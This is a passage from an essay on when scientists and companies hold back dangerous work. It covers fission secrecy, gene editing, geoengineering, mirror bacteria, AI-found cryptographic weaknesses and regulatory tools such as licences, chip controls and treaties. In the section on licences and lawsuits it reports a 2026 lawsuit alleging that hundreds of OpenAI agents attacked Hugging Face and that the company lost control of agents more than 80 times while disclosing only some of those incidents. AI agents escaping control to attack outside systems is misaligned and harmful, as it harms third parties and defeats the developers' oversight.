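In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, Leo Szilard asks other physicists not to publish, as he did in real life. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened from letters, cables and interviews.

News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each split released enough neutrons (particles that can split further atoms), so it was dangerous to reveal how many were released. Only two groups in the world were then trying to measure that number, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. When Szilard proposed secrecy, Fermi replied "Nuts!", but he later agreed to do what the majority wanted.

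Szilard's plan took account of scientists' careers. Laboratories would still send papers to the journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would circulate privately in America, Britain, France and Denmark. By early April, a team in Washington and two leading British physicists had agreed, and Szilard's friends had brought in the editor of the main American physics journal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along with the attempt.

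Joliot-Curie refused the proposal. His team cabled that it was very reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish anyway, and on 22 April his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) appeared in *Nature*. The Columbia physicists then released their own papers.

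The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He feared that if others published first, his group would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

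Joliot-Curie was therefore partly mistaken and partly under competitive pressure. More ethical teaching would probably not have changed his mind, since one of his reasons for publishing was an ethical principle. His article led scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. His refusal alone had serious consequences, although the splitting of uranium was already public knowledge and German physicists might soon have made the measurement themselves.

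A year later Szilard had much more success. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi, who was furious, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

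In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was a step towards plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with bombs. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. The government's only involvement had been to suggest, through an admiral, that the scientists might censor themselves.

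Two things had changed since 1939. Germany was overrunning France, so the danger no longer seemed remote, and Breit relied on editors, who could stop a paper even if its author disagreed. But the silence itself raised suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer mentioned fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

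In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and had much to gain from using it. That probably made the request more persuasive than Szilard's.

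Perhaps a few dozen laboratories could have done the work, nearly all in universities and public institutes. Berg later said that everyone had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this is hard to prove, but no clear violation has come to light.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would become law. Lawyers at the meeting made a strong impression by telling the scientists that they could be sued if someone in a laboratory fell ill. The participants agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Scientists had therefore been asked to wait only seven months, with a good prospect of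 being allowed to continue.

Research funders also backed the moratorium. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists in 1974 to stop the experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued the guidelines requested in the American letter, and a scientist who broke them could lose a grant. Even before then, a biologist who ignored the moratorium would have had to publish the results where the colleagues who judged grant applications could see them.

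Researchers did not always follow the guidelines when they had more to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered DNA to treat two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. Like the third team in the bird flu example, he had gone abroad, but he still had American grants, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

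None of this affected people who worked in secret with funding from elsewhere. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. Berg himself did not think the method would work everywhere. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

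### He Jiankui and the companies that followed

Gene editing became much cheaper and easier after 2012, when scientists described how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A change made in an embryo can pass to all later generations. Two groups of scientists published warnings in March 2015, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. That December, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Unlike the 1974 letter, the summit did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met.

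Many more people could edit human embryos than could have measured neutrons in 1939, since editing took little more than a fertility clinic and a competent molecular biologist. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and a third edited child was born in 2019. The editing was medically unnecessary, because clinics can wash sperm to prevent the father from passing on the virus. It also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people.

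He Jiankui spent hours with William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who told him why he opposed such work. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He intended, and some urged him not to do it. Craig Mello, a Nobel prizewinner who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email and objected, but did not make it public. The case weakens the hope that someone who knows about a dangerous project will report it. Those who knew may have thought that a private objection was enough, or may not have known whom to tell.

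*The CRISPR Journal* published He Jiankui's own principles as the news broke and later retracted them. They included helping families in need and never editing for vanity, and he seems to have believed that he was following them. His project's ethics application also cited a 2017 report by the American National Academies, according to which trials might be permissible under strict conditions. Someone looking for permission could read the report that way by paying little attention to the conditions.

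Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but they carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In Russia the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but the health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead with a pregnancy. Scientists' near-universal condemnation of He may also have deterred others, so it is difficult to tell how much the prison sentence added to the deterrent.

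The deterrent did not last. In May 2025 three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. That same year, investors backed several companies that hoped to develop it, including Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. It says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows the method is safe, so it has not broken the norm that He Jiankui broke. But its founders and investors do not accept that the research should wait.

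American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a trial using edited embryos, which in practice rules out a lawful pregnancy from one in the United States. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates as a location. Berg's warning about companies fits this case well.

### Harvard's balloon and Make Sunsets

Harvard researchers wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release no more than two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. The dust would not have affected the climate. They hoped to improve the computer models used to predict the effects of solar geoengineering.

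In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test their equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The objectors had no legal veto, but the researchers had appointed a committee to listen to objections, needed a partner to launch the balloon, and worked for a university that cared about its reputation.

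Make Sunsets had none of these restraints. In 2022 its founder, Luke Iseman, launched two balloons in Mexico, each containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking anyone's permission. The balloons carried no instruments, so he could not show that they had reached the stratosphere, where particles would stay up long enough to have a meaningful cooling effect. The company raised venture capital and began selling "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their carbon emissions. In January 2023 Mexico announced it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

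Persuasion stopped a careful experiment but not a careless one, much as Max More predicted in 2000 for partial relinquishment. The damage was very small, because noticeably cooling the planet would take roughly a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, or 500 million balloons carrying two kilograms each. Almost anyone can break the norm against releasing particles, but only a state or a very rich organisation could release enough to change the climate, which is what the norm is meant to prevent.

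Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, is closer to being such an organisation. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in new investment, bringing its total to about $75 million, to develop its own reflective particle and a way to spread it. The company said it would deploy the particles only for governments. Critics objected that a firm with investors to repay would have a motive to encourage those governments to buy. At the time, Stardust had not disclosed what its particles were made of, which made it hard for outside scientists to check its safety claims.

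Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. Florida's law allows up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. In April 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets about its launches. More states considered bans in 2025 and 2026. Some supporters of these laws wrongly believe that the trails behind aircraft are secret spraying. The bans are broad enough to stop an experiment like Harvard's, so scientists may learn less about a technology that another country could still use.

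### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, explains that this alarms biologists because antibodies and antibiotics might not work against such a bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. If that is right, mirror bacteria are one of the clearest examples of single-builder harm.

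Nobody can make a mirror cell yet. Some of the scientists behind the warning later explained in Think Global Health that some researchers had hoped to make one, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror cells could produce mirror molecules for medicines. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received American public funding to begin such work, but she abandoned the work when she learned of the risks.

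In December 2024 she and 37 others published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. A passage quoted by the campaign group GMWatch recommends that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders announce they will not support it. JCVI's press release for the paper, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), says that early work had begun but that the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

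Scientists discussed mirror life at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of international experts, warned that other research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. In March 2026 the United Nations secretary-general's scientific advisers said that further progress could reduce the cost of creating it and widen the range of people who might try. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) appeared in November to give officials a common set of facts. These are mostly recommendations and explanations, and none carries penalties.

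Ireland knows of no group now trying to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts estimate that creating one would take another 10 to 30 years. Public funders have more power over such a long project than over one that a single scientist can finish in a fertility clinic, because it needs years of funding before there is anything to sell.

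Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Mirror versions of proteins last longer in the body and seem less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so they could make good drugs. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Neither group needs a mirror bacterium, but if both succeed, someone may be able to combine their methods to make one. A rule against only that final step would allow nearly all this research, but it could be enforced only at that step. A rule that began much earlier would be safer, but drug developers would have to give up something valuable and would be harder to persuade.

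The warning has gone well so far. Like the 1974 letter, it came from people who gave up their own ambitions. But it has not been seriously tested, because renouncing something is easier when nobody can do it yet.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most recent case concerns the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Cryptographers normally publish the weaknesses they find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail how one of the company's models had helped find better attacks on two algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use.

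Later discoveries did concern systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three American agencies said the same in a joint statement covered by Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

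It is less clear whether anyone stopped the research. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause it. The agency also wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement announced no pause.

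VandeHei reports that at least three companies, including Google, had made unexpectedly fast progress toward breaking the encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In a *Fortune* article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave them less sure which systems are safe. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption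 products, but cryptographers without such a financial interest have long made the same argument about testing.

Part of her case resembles the replaceability argument, because it relies on others making the discovery anyway. The argument is stronger here than usual because a careful discoverer can do some good even if a careless one later makes the same discovery. Newer encryption standards without these weaknesses already exist, and an early warning gives people time to adopt them. A laboratory that made a mirror bacterium could not offer a comparable remedy.

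The best reply to Goldwasser is that rivals could steal the findings. If they are years behind but could steal the work next month, more research brings the danger closer. But if they are only months behind, a pause gains little and leaves defenders less well informed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if cryptographic skill spreads as fast, others could find the same weaknesses before many slower organisations have moved. Messages that spies have already copied would remain exposed in any case.

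Withholding the methods therefore looks sensible, and so far it seems to have worked. But conscience was not the only motive, because a company that expects officials to examine its next model has a practical reason to honour their requests. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime.

### Restraint that people forget

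People remember He Jiankui better than the many scientists who could have edited a baby's genes but did not. In 2022, Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, tried to correct for this bias by collecting cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. Maas argued that dangerous weapons nobody built get far less attention in history than those somebody did build. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if its sponsors thought it could.

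His list of technologies that people held back from is surprisingly long. Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten gigatonnes, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. In England, people neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

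The survey is a good reason to doubt claims that a technology is inevitable. It also weakens the replaceability argument, because it suggests that a reckless rival is often less likely to step in than people in a race believe. It is weaker evidence for ethical teaching. Maas found that sponsors often stopped because of cost, rivalry between departments or doubts that the technology would work, and in only a few cases because of moral concern, public pressure or a treaty. He called the survey preliminary and said many of the cases needed more study.

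Most of the weapons on the list belonged to governments, so a few officials could cancel them. Maas thought restraint was easier when one institution controlled the work, when development was long and uncertain with no profitable product along the way, and when the public disliked the idea. He saw these features less in AI. Secret violations are as easy to overlook as quiet restraint, so restraint can also seem more successful than it was. For years, any list of failures would have omitted the Soviet weapons programme.

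### Comparing the cases

The table describes each case at the time of the appeal. Several entries are rough judgements, especially those on visibility and profit.

| Case | Capable actors | Cost of going ahead | Visibility | Private gain | Legal or other backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction papers, 1939 | Two groups, with more likely to follow | Low | High, since the act was publication | Scientific credit and research money | None | Failed, though a second attempt worked in the US in 1940 |
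| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Fairly high once results appeared | Little at first | Funders, then NIH guidelines | Held, then gave way to rules |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Many clinics and biologists | Moderate | Low until a birth | Fame and possible business | Weak in China until 2019 | Broken by one team |
| Solar geoengineering | Almost anyone for a token release, few for real cooling | Tiny for a token release, very high for cooling | Low for a token release, high for cooling | Sales and investment | Little until 2023 | Stopped Harvard but not Make Sunsets |
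| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None yet | High | Moderate | Little so far | Mostly recommendations, plus funders' control of money | Held so far |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | At least three companies | High | Very low | Little for a company that obeys the law | Government pressure | Methods withheld so far |

Having few capable actors did not guarantee restraint, since one of only two groups refused to hold back in 1939. Visibility did not determine the outcome either, because Joliot-Curie published openly, while the AI companies kept a secret that few outsiders could have checked. Restraint held best where going ahead offered little private gain and a funder or government could penalize those who refused. It failed where somebody wanted credit, fame or customers and did not need the objectors' help. This suggests that persuasion works mainly on people who depend on the community that is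 asking, and is less likely to restrain a well-funded company or a self-financed fanatic.

The attempts to keep fission research secret in 1939 and 1940 are perhaps the best evidence on voluntary restraint, because they involved the same technology and many of the same people. The first attempt failed, but the same plan worked in America in 1940, when editors agreed to hold back papers. War had broken out in the meantime, however, so the comparison cannot show how much of the success was due to the editors and how much to fear.

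Six cases are too few to establish the pattern. If three succeeded and three failed, and each of the table's five features were favourable in three cases chosen at random, a given feature would have a 1 in 20 chance of exactly matching the successes. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 23 per cent. Low gain and outside backing also tend to occur together here, so these cases cannot show which mattered more. Two of the three successes are recent and could still fail, since a single mirror bacterium or leaked method would reverse the result, but He's experiment will remain a failure of restraint.

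## How reckless developers can be stopped

Builders who need neither money nor approval from the people asking them to hold back will go ahead unless someone stops them. Step 6 of the argument is that society can stop them without sacrificing too much. Even ignoring those sacrifices, stopping builders is much easier for some technologies than for others, because it depends on what they have to buy and how easily outsiders can see the work.

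### Persuasion backed by a threat

Regulators have long disagreed about whether to persuade companies or punish them. In 1992 Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave the best-known answer, which they called responsive regulation. An inspector should start with persuasion and get tougher only with companies that fail to cooperate. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, had already drawn the idea as a pyramid. From the bottom up, his example has these levels:

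1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. closing the plant or suspending its licence
6. revoking the licence

Most of the work happens at the bottom, and a company that mends its ways goes back there.

The pyramid needs tough penalties at the top because some managers obey only when it pays, and they will take advantage of an inspector who they know can do nothing but talk. It needs persuasion at the bottom, since most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws. Braithwaite argues that treating law-abiding managers as crooks destroys their goodwill. Companies then teach one another how to resist inspectors and look for loopholes, which officials close with ever more detailed rules. Prosecution is also expensive, and an inspectorate that prosecutes every mine owner will have little time left to visit mines.

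Braithwaite (2018) argues that punishment can make people defiant and that under most conditions this outweighs the deterrent effect. Punishment could do serious damage in a virus laboratory. If a scientist loses her licence after reporting a minor leak, her colleagues will probably not report the next one.

Chester Bowles, who helped to run American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would obey as long as they believed that the government would punish the evaders. The students who stopped contributing to a common project when others kept their money behaved much like this 75 per cent.

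A regulator also needs the intermediate penalties in the middle of the pyramid. Braithwaite observed that some agencies had only one effective power, such as taking a television station off the air. That power is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever use it, and the stations know that. An AI regulator whose only power was to switch off a model used by millions of people would have the same problem.

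The evidence for responsive regulation is moderately good. Braithwaite and a colleague studied 96 Australian agencies and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Their data could not show whether these agencies got better results. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policies such as inspections significantly deterred companies, and they did not do so consistently. Combinations of measures did better, and the researchers compared them to Braithwaite's approach.

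However, corporate crime mostly does cumulative harm, so price controls that 95 per cent of firms obey have worked. The same rate of obedience may not be enough when a single builder can cause the harm. The pyramid also depends on the regulator dealing with the company again, so that a fine can improve its later conduct. A regulator of engineered viruses therefore has to act on preparations, such as an unsafe laboratory or a suspicious order. It sometimes has to start near the top of the pyramid, because a warning letter would be an inadequate response to a person caught assembling the smallpox genome.

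### Too early to know, too late to act

To act on preparations, governments must know which ones are dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that they usually find out too late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive because companies, workers and customers depend on the technology. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

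*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, checks the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds it real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, engineers can predict what a new engine will emit, and doctors already know what the fumes do to lungs. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads, but they eventually made manufacturers clean them up.

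Nuclear power is a harder case, since a rare accident can have complicated causes that nobody foresaw. Collingridge thought it a prime example of his dilemma. Yet the article counts its safety record as a success, even including the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which will cause an estimated 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused about 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Nuclear power was easier to regulate because there were fairly few plants, run by technically competent organisations and fitted with several layers of safety equipment.

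The article concedes that catching up late works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The technologies discussed here don't meet that condition. Mirror bacteria are still a favourable case, because biologists worked out how they might do harm before anyone could make them. AI is a less favourable case, because it is widespread, loosely defined and does harm in ways that depend on how people respond to it. The article finds that risks are hardest to manage when a technology has these features. If a government waits for proof, a dangerous model may already be on thousands of computers, but if it acts early, it may restrict the wrong thing.

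### Licences and lawsuits

A licence lets a regulator refuse a reckless applicant before any harm occurs. Licensing needs a clear definition of the licensed activity, inspectors who understand the work, and some way of finding people who never apply. It usually fails at the last of these. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to a book calling for a halt to advanced AI, notes that every American state licenses hairdressers in arguing that humanity is quite able to restrain technology. Humanity is able to, but licensing hairdressers can succeed even if a few people work without a licence, while licensing advanced AI might fail if even one reckless developer does.

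Liability makes a builder pay for the harm it causes. A court needs a victim and a culprit who can pay, but no culprit can pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It will therefore go ahead for a profit of $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the project first, but it would not help against someone who wants the disaster to happen.

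California regulates developers of advanced AI through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers with revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

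California's AI safety law resembles what Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, in which companies write the rules and the state enforces them. Developers don't need a licence from the state to train a model, and a reckless company can write a weak plan. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against it. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out its law to influence governments elsewhere.

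California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In July about 700 of the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

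The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, though, and the state also wants the company's profits from the alleged conduct and an order to stop it. A more basic problem is that a law that relies on developers to report incidents can't uncover the ones they miss. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

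Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The strictest proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would require laboratories to get a permit for advanced work and open their computers and buildings to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison, and employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would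 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). The permit requirement and penalties would apply only inside the United States.

### Controlling a scarce ingredient

If everyone who builds a technology needs some rare material, governments can track the material instead of the people. This works even against builders nobody has identified, provided the material is hard to make, hard to replace and sold by few suppliers.

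Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb, meets these conditions best. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a bomb. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, while enriching uranium takes many precise centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of such equipment. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

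Controls on nuclear technology have failed when a supplier was willing to evade them. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Intelligence agencies infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to Italy and searched. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, but Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought.

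Synthetic DNA is a much weaker control point. Laboratories order it by post, and careful suppliers check who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders and are often said to have about 80 per cent of the market. At the start of 2026, neither American nor EU law required every supplier to screen. A 2024 American framework told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even in force, the framework would not have covered suppliers whose customers had no federal money. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

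Such a law would leave gaps. A supplier in a country without one can fill orders that others refuse, and a laboratory with its own desktop synthesiser may not need a supplier at all. Screening can also fail where it exists. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Making a virus still takes skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest, so screening does not have to be perfect to be useful. But a determined buyer needs only one careless seller, which makes the consortium's restraint a weakest-link good.

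Advanced AI chips fall somewhere between uranium and DNA in how easily they can be controlled. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report a correlation of 0.965 between the computing power used to train a model (on a logarithmic scale) and a combined measure of its abilities. They propose that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium, with exporters tracking every shipment and the chips themselves including features that reveal their location.

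Chips are harder to control than uranium in some ways. Ordinary businesses own huge numbers of them, smugglers can resell them, and they don't give off radiation. The number of chips needed for a given result also keeps falling. Chip controls can slow the training of a new model, but they do little to restrict a model people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

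### Two treaties

One country's controls don't apply to developers elsewhere, so governments have tried to restrain one another through treaties. Comparing two treaties from the same period shows how inspections can help.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1968 | 1972 |
| In force | 1970 | 1975 |
| Members | About 190 states | Nearly 190 states |
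| What it forbids | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five states that already had them | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons |
| Inspections | Regular, by the IAEA | None |
| Largest known violation | Iraq's secret programme, until 1991 | The Soviet programme, until about 1992 |

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since many governments gave up their programmes because of cost or because an ally offered protection. But inspections gave each government some assurance that its neighbours weren't building weapons either.

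The inspectors also missed Iraq's bomb programme before 1991. They regularly visited the country's declared sites while Iraqi scientists worked on the bomb elsewhere, sometimes in nearby buildings. Only defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that their samples did not match the government's account of its plutonium. Other countries then knew that North Korea was probably cheating but still failed to stop it.

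The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official sponsors, and it began the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time it signed. Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, did much of the work. By the late 1980s it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

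In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. If one employee in 50 had been willing to report it, as in the earlier example of a secret project, Biopreparat would have had 600 potential informants. A police state kept employees quiet for 15 years, and many of them believed the Americans were doing the same.

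Inspections can miss a biological weapons programme because a tank that grows anthrax can also grow vaccine, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. The United States gave this reason, among others, when it rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest drug companies. That may be right about small laboratories, but it is harder to believe of Biopreparat, which had 30,000 employees and some plants that could make anthrax by the tonne.

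### Force

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes often enough to leave a record.

| Attack | What followed |
|---|---|
| Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway, 1943–44 | German scientists stayed short of heavy water, though they were not close to a bomb |
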